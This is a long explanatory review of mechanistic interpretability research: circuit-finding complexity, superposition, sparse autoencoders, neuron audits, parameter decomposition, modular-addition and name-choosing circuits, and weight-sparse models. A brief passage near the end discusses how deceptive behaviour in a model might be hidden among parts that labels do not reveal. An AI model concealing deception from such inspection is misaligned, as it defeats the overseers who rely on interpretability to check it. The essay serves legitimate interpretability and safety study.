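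Wolfram makes the stronger claim, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, that training usually finds some complicated computation that "just happens to achieve the right results" rather than building a mechanism. People could trace the computation's steps, but there would be no general explanation of it in human terms.

Wolfram's evidence comes from models small enough to draw in full. In one, called a rule array, each cell follows one of two rules, such as rule 4 or rule 146, at each step. These choices act as the model's weights. He trained the arrays by changing one choice at random and keeping the change unless it made the result worse. He trained some to produce a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps, and others to compute logical functions. Another array came close to computing a numerical function after 50,000 random changes. Different runs found different solutions, and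 most looked jumbled.

The experiments show that blind trial and error can solve a task without producing anything a person would recognise as a design, but not that the solutions have no simpler description. Wolfram judged them mostly by looking at pictures, and he expected the processes to be irreducible but didn't prove it. Rule 146, one of the two rules he combined, also looks random in pictures, yet Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact macro-description of it by a systematic search. Their description might not hold when rule 146 is mixed with rule 4, but a similar search might find others.

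Some of Wolfram's own arrays were easy to understand, including a few that lasted 50 steps and had simple solutions. He also tried starting from a uniform array and making the best available change each time instead of a random one. This led to a very mechanical solution on a task of this kind, but it got stuck on the numerical function. Gradient descent doesn't make its changes at random either, so results from random changes may be a poor guide to what it produces.

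Wolfram also built arrays by hand that a reader can follow, and these were considerably larger than the ones training found. This is good evidence that readable solutions can take more space, but we can't infer from it what happens in a network with billions of weights, which may have room for them. What a system learns to represent also depends on its task. Representing something like the subject of a sentence helps a system predict text, but doesn't help it make a pattern last 50 steps.

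Wolfram's account is not true of every trained network. The absolute-value network's mechanism can be written on one line, and interchange interventions showed that BERT had learned part of the logical structure of its task. Wolfram allows for "pockets of computational reducibility", in which simple laws hold, but doubts that these pockets will always be the ones people care about. His models make that doubt reasonable, but they don't show how much of a language model the pockets cover.

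### Explanations that cost too much to find

Even if every network had a short explanation, finding it could take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied this problem for circuits in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. The whole network is always sufficient, so the useful question is whether a small circuit is too.

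Checking one circuit is easy, but a network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 possible circuits. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A clever method might skip most of those checks, so Adolfi and colleagues had to show that no method can do so for every network.

They did this by turning a famous hard problem into a question about circuits. Suppose some guests at a party know each other, and you want to know whether there are ten guests who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues construct a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. They set the weights so that a small sufficient circuit exists exactly when the party contains a group of k mutual acquaintances. The circuit has this many neurons:

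k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

For a group of ten, that is 10 + 45 + 2 = 57. A fast way to find small circuits in any network would therefore also solve the party problem for any party. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Computer scientists believe no fast method exists for the party problem, and the result depends on that belief, known as the conjecture that P ≠ NP.

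Settling for a slightly larger circuit doesn't solve the problem. Under the same conjecture, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close as you like in percentage terms. These two results leave open a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues also rule out, under widely believed conjectures, fast methods that are correct with high probability or on all but a few networks.

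*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions and found that some are easy.

| Question about a network | Is there a fast method for every network? |
|---|---|
| Which neurons respond strongly to one given set of inputs and weakly to another? | Yes |
| Which circuit is sufficient for one input, and what is one neuron it can't do without? | Yes |
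| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most 57 neurons for one input? | No, if P ≠ NP and the limit can grow with the network |
| Can removing at most 57 neurons change the output for one input? | No, if P ≠ NP and the limit can grow with the network |

To answer the second question, you can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form a sufficient circuit, and the last one removed is one that circuit needs. With 1,000 neurons, this takes at most 1,000 runs. But the circuit could contain 900 neurons that do nothing useful, because the method only establishes that one neuron in it is needed. Adolfi and colleagues think this is why automatic methods that remove one component at a time often find something interesting but don't reliably find the smallest circuit.

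The hard questions stay hard even when the network is shallow. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still than finding one that matches it on a single input. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a standard logic problem and use existing software that often solves large cases. They can't efficiently do the same for all inputs unless another widely held conjecture is false. Assurance requires a circuit that matches the network on every input, which can be much harder to find than one that matches it in every test.

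All these hardness results concern the worst case. Any fast method must fail on some networks, but those may not include the networks people train. The proof uses networks built to contain a party puzzle, and gradient descent may never produce anything like them. The standard logic problem is just as hard in the worst case, but software solves many practical examples because they have structure it can exploit.

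Adolfi and colleagues study the worst case anyway because nobody yet knows what helpful structure trained networks have, and because existing methods often disagree with one another or find circuits that don't match the network. They take these failures as evidence against helpful structure, but the methods may just be poor. Redundancy could make the search easier, since a network with many small circuits for the same task would offer more chances to find one.

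The proofs also concern circuits made of individual neurons, usually with a limit on the circuit's size. An explanation doesn't have to use the smallest circuit, and single neurons are often a bad choice of parts. Researchers may be able to ask easier questions if they find parts that correspond more closely to what the network represents.

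## Finding readable parts inside a language model

Local analysis needs parts that people can explain one at a time. Developers build a language model from neurons, attention heads and layers, but training doesn't necessarily give each of these a single job. Researchers therefore have to choose how to divide the model, and a poor choice can waste their effort, as it did when Jonas and Kording damaged a chip one transistor at a time.

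### Neurons that respond to several things

Neurons are the obvious parts to examine. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out that a researcher who reads them directly needs no second trained model, can remove a neuron to test what it does, and can repeat the measurement on another model of the same design. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, nobody could find anything relevant that cats and cars share, so the neuron seemed to combine two unrelated features.

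The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The smallest example has three features and two neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours. If the activations can be negative, each colour can have its own pair of them:

| Colour present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
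| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect red, a neuron in the next layer multiplies the two activations by red's own pair of numbers, adds the results and applies the ReLU rule. If only red is present, the sum is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If only green is present, the sum is −0.5 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. Blue also gives 0, so the later neuron responds only to red. The same method works for green and blue. But someone who studied only neuron 1 would see it react to all three colours.

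The trick works badly when colours appear together. If red and green are both present, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer reads each colour at half strength. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and every colour is lost. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, few of which are present at once. If each colour appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any colour have more than one. If each appears in half of the inputs, half of the inputs have at least two.

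*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, still calls superposition a hypothesis for large language models. Language seems well suited to it, since most topics are absent from most texts. But finding neurons with several meanings doesn't prove superposition, as the title of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. In the earlier example of p + q and p − q, both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons.

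### Training a second network to find the features

In the colour example, no single neuron stands for green, but a particular combination of the two neurons does. Researchers call such a combination a direction. In a real network they know neither the directions nor how many there are, so they train a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find them:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one point in the network.
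2. The autoencoder's first layer turns each recorded list into a much longer list of numbers, the latents: f = ReLU(Ax + a).
3. Its second layer tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents: x̂ = Bf + b. Each column of B is the direction that belongs to one latent, and has length 1.
4. Gradient descent adjusts A, B, a and b to make |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) as small as possible. The first term is the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty that favours using few latents at a time. The researchers choose λ to set the balance.
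5. A person or another language model reads the texts on which each latent is highest and gives it a label, such as "text in French".

Autoencoders have found features that weren't visible in single neurons. The image model InceptionV1 has neurons that detect curves at different angles, but some angles are missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used autoencoders to find detectors for some of the missing angles, and to split some neurons that respond to several things into features that respond to fewer.

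The penalty can also produce latents for features that the network doesn't store. Suppose red and green often appear together. Rebuilding the activations 0.5 and 0.87 from the red and green latents incurs a penalty of two, one for each latent. A fourth latent for yellow, pointing in the direction of this combination, would incur a penalty of only one. An autoencoder with room for it will therefore tend to add it, even if the network treats red and green separately.

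In larger autoencoders, broad latents tend to split into several narrower ones. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have one latent for every training example. Hu and colleagues conclude that the latents aren't a unique way to divide up a network's activity, so they aren't enough to determine its mechanisms. By 2025 this had become a practical problem. Different teams that mapped the same model got different results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026). A latent labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God.

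In a 2025 control experiment, revised in 2026, researchers trained autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. They found latents that looked interpretable by the usual scores, even though these models had learned nothing about French or God. This may be because text is already full of patterns, which a random network largely preserves since similar inputs lead to similar activations. A latent for French may then reflect the text rather than anything the network learned to do with it. Some latents from trained models clearly came from learned computation, but average scores often couldn't show whether an autoencoder had found any of these. Like alignment maps, autoencoders therefore need to be checked on an untrained copy of the model.

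### Cammarata's case for neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher who had helped popularize superposition, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, he writes that most neurons in modern models are readable as they are. If so, researchers can study the network directly instead of training a second one to untangle it.

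Cammarata had co-written the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. When he looked at its images again and asked himself what one thing they might show, he almost immediately saw a V shape. A cat's face is pointed, and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that the essay was revised on 30 October and now states that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

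Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic review, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which come from Italy. The example illustrates Cammarata's point that a seemingly random mix may have a hidden theme, but it also shows how easily someone could invent a theme afterwards. The V-shape interpretation is better supported than an invented theme because it makes predictions about other images. It fits pool tables, for example, which are unrelated to cats or cars.

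Cammarata thinks most of the remaining confusion comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the end result might think the neuron detected two unrelated things. Another neuron, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*, responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to encoded web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

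His argument against superposition in InceptionV1 rests mainly on retraining it. He had originally found almost no readable neurons in its last layer. When he retrained it with later improvements to the design, but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so a single neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If the small versions relied on superposition, their neurons should have combined unrelated things.

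Cammarata also withdraws an older piece of evidence. He and Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. He now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Other work gives some reason to expect readable neurons. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that if a network codes its inputs sparsely, keeps its activations at or above zero and has to save energy, the best arrangement gives each neuron a single meaning. Many language models don't meet these conditions because their neurons can have negative activations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) looked for neurons that recur across separately trained models, using models with 80 million to 30 billion parameters. Larger models have more of these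 recurring neurons, and they are more selective, but they make up a smaller share of all neurons.

Even if every neuron had one meaning, a language model could still use superposition elsewhere. Its layers pass information by adding their results to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which is usually much shorter than the list of all neurons. Goodfire trained a small model in which 12,288 neurons all write to a stream of 768 numbers. If each neuron has its own meaning, those meanings must share the numbers in the stream.

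### What the audits counted

Cammarata's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Each neuron's activation in this model is the product of two numbers, either of which can be positive or negative, so it can be strongly positive on one kind of text and strongly negative on another. A pole is one of these two signs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

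Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", makes neurons look simpler. A neuron that responds to French when positive and to sport when negative has two unrelated functions, but it counts as two poles with one function each. If 90% of poles have one function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then about 81% of neurons have one function at each pole.

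Figures for GPT-2 XL, an older model, seem to show great progress. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could explain only about 5,200 of its 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, which is too small to explain the difference.

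The two percentages measure different things, as Mowshowitz also notes. In 2023, the researchers had one language model write an explanation of each neuron, then had a model use the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on new text. The score depended on how well the predicted and real activations correlated. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, reached a correlation of 0.8. The 1.7% comes from the project's most generous measure.

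The newer figure counts neurons with one main meaning. A reader can see that a neuron is mainly about ships without being able to predict its activation on every word. Better tools have presumably helped too, but the two figures alone don't show how much. To find out, someone would have to apply the old test to explanations written with the new tools, or the new test to explanations from 2023.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that several of Cammarata's examples still look to Nanda like neurons with more than one meaning. Cammarata partly concedes the point in a footnote. The share of neurons with a single meaning depends on what people count as one meaning and on how many weak activations they include.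 For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata doesn't think a single score matters much, and gave one because early readers wanted a rough number.

*NeuronScope* (2026) shows how much the number of meanings found in a neuron can depend on the rule for counting them. Its method breaks descriptions of a neuron into small conditions and groups similar ones. A version of this method found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It can count a word's use as a preposition and its use to express a cause as separate meanings, where a less strict reader might count one.

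Five related meanings are manageable for local analysis if someone lists them all. A researcher who knows that a neuron responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" can predict its activation equally well whether she calls that one meaning or three. But Nanda's objection matters if someone replaces the list with a single label. A search of the labels for neurons about home repairs would miss this one if its label was "iy".

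### How many neurons matter at once

Even perfectly readable neurons would be hard to use if every prediction depended on all of them. Curt Tigges and colleagues tested this dependence in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). They kept the strongest neurons for each token, set the others to zero, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts in each layer raised the prediction error by only 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026).

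These sparsity figures came from one model and left out a group of neurons that is always on. When inneratom-ai included these neurons, the share was about 18% by Goodfire's rule, and 12% when it selected neurons from all layers in a single pool. It then tested 23 open models with the same limit on the error. Within each of four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron label per second, reading the labels for a single token in the largest model would take about 79 hours.

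Describing a circuit with an autoencoder's latents instead of the model's own neurons may not reduce the number of parts to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons outside the attention layers are as sparse a set of parts as autoencoder latents, and used this to build a method that traces circuits made of neurons. This weakens one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder, particularly since autoencoders also introduce an error when they rebuild the activations. But a circuit with few neurons could still be made of neurons that nobody understands.

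Studying neurons also misses the attention layers, which have no neurons of this kind. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, expects researchers to need several tools. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes the ordinary layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, and suggests studying attention with a different method that splits up the weights themselves.

### Splitting the weights

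Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for parts in a network's weights instead of its activations. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition. Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and two outputs:

output 1 = 3a + b = 2(a + b) + (a − b)

output 2 = a + 3b = 2(a + b) − (a − b)

The right-hand sides split the layer into two pieces, one that depends only on a + b and one that depends only on a − b. If a and b are equal, the second piece contributes nothing, so we can remove it without changing either output. If b is −a, we can remove the first piece instead. Splitting the layer by output would be less useful, because we would need both of those pieces in either case.

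Braun and colleagues call such a piece a subcomponent. Each one calculates a single weighted sum of a layer's inputs and adds multiples of it to the outputs. In a real network nobody knows the right split in advance, so gradient descent searches for pieces that meet four requirements:

1. They add up to the original weights. A leftover piece holds any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. As few pieces as possible matter for any one input.
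3. The pieces that matter are enough to produce the output, whichever of the other pieces are also switched on.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network could count as a single piece.

The third requirement is the strictest. Imagine 100 pieces that supposedly don't matter for some input, of which 50 raise an output by 1 and 50 lower it by 1. Removing all 100 changes nothing because their effects cancel out, so a simple test would wrongly suggest that they don't matter. Removing a random half typically changes the output by about 5, which is easier to notice. Removing only the 50 that raise it lowers the output by 50.

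There are far too many combinations of pieces to test one by one, as with the possible circuits in a network. Braun and colleagues therefore test random combinations, then use gradient descent in reverse to search for the combination that does the most damage. This search, which they call adversarial, also changes the strength of pieces by degrees instead of only switching them on or off. Training then improves the split until the search does less damage.

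This requirement also helps to prevent the yellow latent that an autoencoder might learn. Suppose a decomposition has pieces for red and green, plus a yellow piece that has the same effect as both together. On an input with both colours, it could mark only yellow as important, instead of both red and green. But the test may then switch red and green back on, which makes the output too large. When Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed about the same. The comparable methods they tested, which are close relatives of autoencoders, split their features further as they were made larger.

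Braun and colleagues tried the method on a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 main tables of weights into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, a token needed 205 of these, or 2.1%. In the second of the four attention layers, one subcomponent responds to words such as "and" and "but", and another to punctuation and line breaks. Most of the attention subcomponents spread over several heads, which supports the view that heads are the wrong parts to study. They also changed how the model predicts emoticons by manually editing the relevant weights.

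To see how much of the model's ability the pieces retain, they compared the decomposed model with earlier stages of the original's training:

| Subcomponents switched on | Share of the original's training that gives equally good predictions |
|---|---|
| All, without the leftover piece | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 27% |
| Only those with any estimated importance | 12% |

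These shares make the losses look large because a model improves slowly late in training, so a small rise in error cancels the gains from much of the training. Even so, the roughly 205 pieces that supposedly matter for a token don't fully reproduce the model's prediction.

A longer adversarial search also breaks the decomposition. Braun and colleagues measured the difference between the original and altered predictions, where 0 means no difference. It was 0.8 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. They argue that resisting every attack wouldn't necessarily be desirable. With thousands of pieces to strengthen or weaken, a long enough search can presumably assemble a computation that the original network never performs. But then researchers need another way to decide when an attack has exposed a real mistake. The model is also about 15,000 times smaller than Mistral's trillion-parameter one, so we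 don't yet know how well the method works on a model that large.

### What a label leaves open

People usually label a part by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. A good label lets them predict roughly when the part will be active, but a local analysis must also explain what the part passes on. Cammarata's Titanic neuron seemed to have a second, unrelated function until he noticed that it often predicts "boat" as the next word. His labelling tool had used only the preceding words. The labelling tool that Braun and colleagues used similarly didn't detect that two subcomponents tend to respond to the position just after the first token of a text, rather than to any particular meaning.

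A part can also be active without affecting the output, because later parts may suppress its effect. Braun and colleagues therefore record separately how strongly a subcomponent responds to an input and whether the output depends on that subcomponent. Cammarata has come to think of neurons more as gates than as names for things, and finds it more useful to ask what a neuron lets through than what it detects.

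Labels are least reliable about rare cases. Strong activations are easy to find and read, but a part may also respond weakly to many other things, and those responses may matter on some input nobody has looked at. Nanda doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture even of neurons they partly understand, and worries about what such neurons might do together. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of labelled features would describe everything a model computes. Some basic parts may not match any concept people have. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy, which would look like a jumble to a researcher who had never studied thermodynamics.

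Cammarata is more optimistic, but he thinks deceptive behaviour is probably built from smaller parts that researchers will struggle to recognise until they examine what the parts do. So he doesn't expect to find deception in a model by searching its labels for the word.

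## Whether explained parts add up to an explained network

A list of readable parts doesn't explain a network until someone shows how the parts work together. Wentworth argued that most of the difficulty lies in this step. This is easiest to test in a network that does only one thing.

### Adding numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The network had four attention heads followed by one layer of 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

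They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, with angles measured clockwise from the top, 9 + 5 works like this:

1. Each number becomes the cosine and sine of its angle. The 9 is at 270 degrees, which gives 0 and −1. The 5 is at 150 degrees, which gives −0.87 and 0.5.
2. Two rules from school trigonometry turn these into the cosine and sine of the combined angle:
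   cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
   sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87
   These values belong to 60 degrees, where the 2 is.
3. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(a + b − c). The 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the 8 on the opposite side scores −1.
4. The answer with the highest score wins.

With 113 numbers on one circle, consecutive numbers are only about 3 degrees apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this problem by using five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times that angle apart. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

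Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing parts of the network with their formulas. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were each described well by waves from a single circle, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the network's error by only 3% and left its accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five circles from the output did serious damage. Keeping only the five circles cut the error by 70%, so the explanation left out mostly noise that made the network slightly worse.

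Explaining the parts also cleared up a puzzle about the whole network. Early in training, it memorised the sums it had seen and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it fairly suddenly began getting nearly all of them right. Nanda and colleagues measured the circles during training and found that the mechanism had been growing since about pass 1,400. The jump came only when training removed the memorised answers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric addition in a network of a different design, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

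### A black box inside the explained network

This account had a gap in step 2, which requires multiplication, but ReLU neurons don't multiply. Nanda and colleagues knew the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turned one into the other.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled the gap for a closely related network that adds numbers from 0 to 58. Its attention layer averages the two points on the circle. On the 12-hour clock, the average of the points for 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, halfway between them. Twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock. So the layer of neurons only has to double an angle to get the answer.

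It does this with neurons whose preferred angles are spread around the circle. A neuron with the preferred angle φ is active when the angle θ of the midpoint is within 90 degrees of φ, and it raises the scores of answers near 2φ. If there were infinitely many such neurons, evenly spread, an answer at angle ψ would get this score:

∫ ReLU[cos(θ − φ)] cos(ψ − 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2θ − ψ)

The score is highest when ψ is twice θ, as it should be. The real network has 512 neurons for four circles, and each neuron acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. Yip and colleagues found the total was within 3% to 5% of the exact integral.

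A smaller puzzle remained. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, like 12 and 6 on a clock, their average is the centre, which has no direction, so the network's scores should be weak for such pairs. But a formula without this weakness explained 98% of the variation in the scores, while the formula with it explained only 86%. As with the earlier puzzle, the difference came from a mechanism. Each neuron has a faint second wave, at twice its main frequency, that helps most when the two numbers are opposite each other. This wave would have been easy to dismiss as noise.

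Yip and colleagues also tried to prove that the layer works without testing it on every sum. Their proof puts an upper limit on the error of between 48% and 70%, depending on the circle, although the real error is at most 5%. The proof can't account for how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel out. The weak guarantee hardly matters for this network, because all 3,481 sums can be tested. A short proof would be much more valuable for a language model, which nobody can test on every possible text. The mechanism also varies between networks. Of the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, as the explanation requires.

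### Twenty-six heads to choose a name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain a complete behaviour in a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" over "John", and it favours the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. A simple rule is enough for this task: find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

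The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking at each stage for heads whose ablation weakened the following stage. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name. Including helper heads, the circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. One group lowers the score of the correct name, perhaps because this limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

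When Wang and colleagues ablated every head except the 26 in their explanation, the model kept 87% of its margin in favour of the right name. This tests faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. The neuron layers stayed on throughout, and nobody explained what they contributed.

A harder test removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares the two. If the 26 heads are the whole mechanism, the removal should do the same harm to both. There are about 67 million possible sets of heads to remove, too many for the researchers to try them all. The circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they picked heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, they found sets whose removal made the full model and the circuit differ by nearly the whole original margin. The heads in these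 sets usually came from several groups and had no obvious theme.

### Why removing a part can seem to do little

Wang and colleagues also removed all the name movers at once, expecting the behaviour to collapse, but the margin fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which normally contributed less or did something slightly different, now produced the name. This compensation, called self-repair, can make an ablated part look less important than it is.

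The researchers guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches parts off and so favors networks with backup parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues then found the same compensation in models trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several models and on ordinary text, but described it as imperfect and noisy.

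Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. Some parts oppose the signal of an earlier part all the time, like a brake that is always slightly on. Removing the signal removes what they oppose. Ahmad and colleagues describe a part's contribution to the right answer by a straight line:

E = own + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the earlier signal, which is 1 in the undamaged model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. The slope γ is fixed. Suppose own and γ are both −1. The part then contributes −2 in the undamaged model and −1 with the signal removed. Anyone who compares the two runs will see the contribution rise by 1 and may think the part is compensating for the lost signal, although the same rule determines its contribution in both runs.

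They tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true. They adjusted the one or two neurons that mattered most and measured the effect on 81 later parts. Of these, 68 reliably responded as the line predicts, 52 as counterweights and 16 by passing the signal on. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit also followed the rule, all as counterweights. The rule holds only for signal strengths that occur naturally, and the 81 parts all had weights that already linked them to words for true or false. If the rule holds more widely, self-repair is much less of a threat to piecewise explanation, because researchers could measure γ for each part and correct for it.

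### Training a model to be readable

Another way to get simpler circuits is to train a network with too few connections to form complicated ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left. Each neuron could therefore connect to only a few others.

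Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

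Another task is to decide how many square brackets should close a list, which depends on whether the list is inside another list. The model does this with an attention head that averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the circuit helped predict the behavior of networks that had not been trained to be readable.

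These circuits also passed a stricter ablation test than the GPT-2 circuit had. Wang and colleagues replaced each removed head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template. That average still carried any information those sentences shared, such as the fact that a name comes next. Gao and colleagues used averages over the model's whole training text, which removes most of that information. When they instead ablated only the circuit, the model failed at the task. They still don't consider replacing outputs with averages a perfect test.

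Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser makes it more readable but less capable. A larger model can improve on both counts, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. They closely examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these models remain uninterpreted.

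Later work examined single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with translators between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. They call these results preliminary.

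### Gao's case for aiming at full understanding

Leo Gao, the paper's first author, argues that this kind of research is making measurable progress towards fully understanding neural networks. Full understanding has no exact definition, but researchers can still check whether explanations are getting simpler and passing harder tests. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Gao considers this a good sign for the field's direction, because the measures can track much more progress before they stop being useful.

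He mainly compares the sparse circuits with the GPT-2 circuit, which has 26 heads of 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels in all, and leaves out the neurons. The sparse circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviour he considers roughly as complex. He next hopes for a readable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers could learn from such a model how to build a readable GPT-2.

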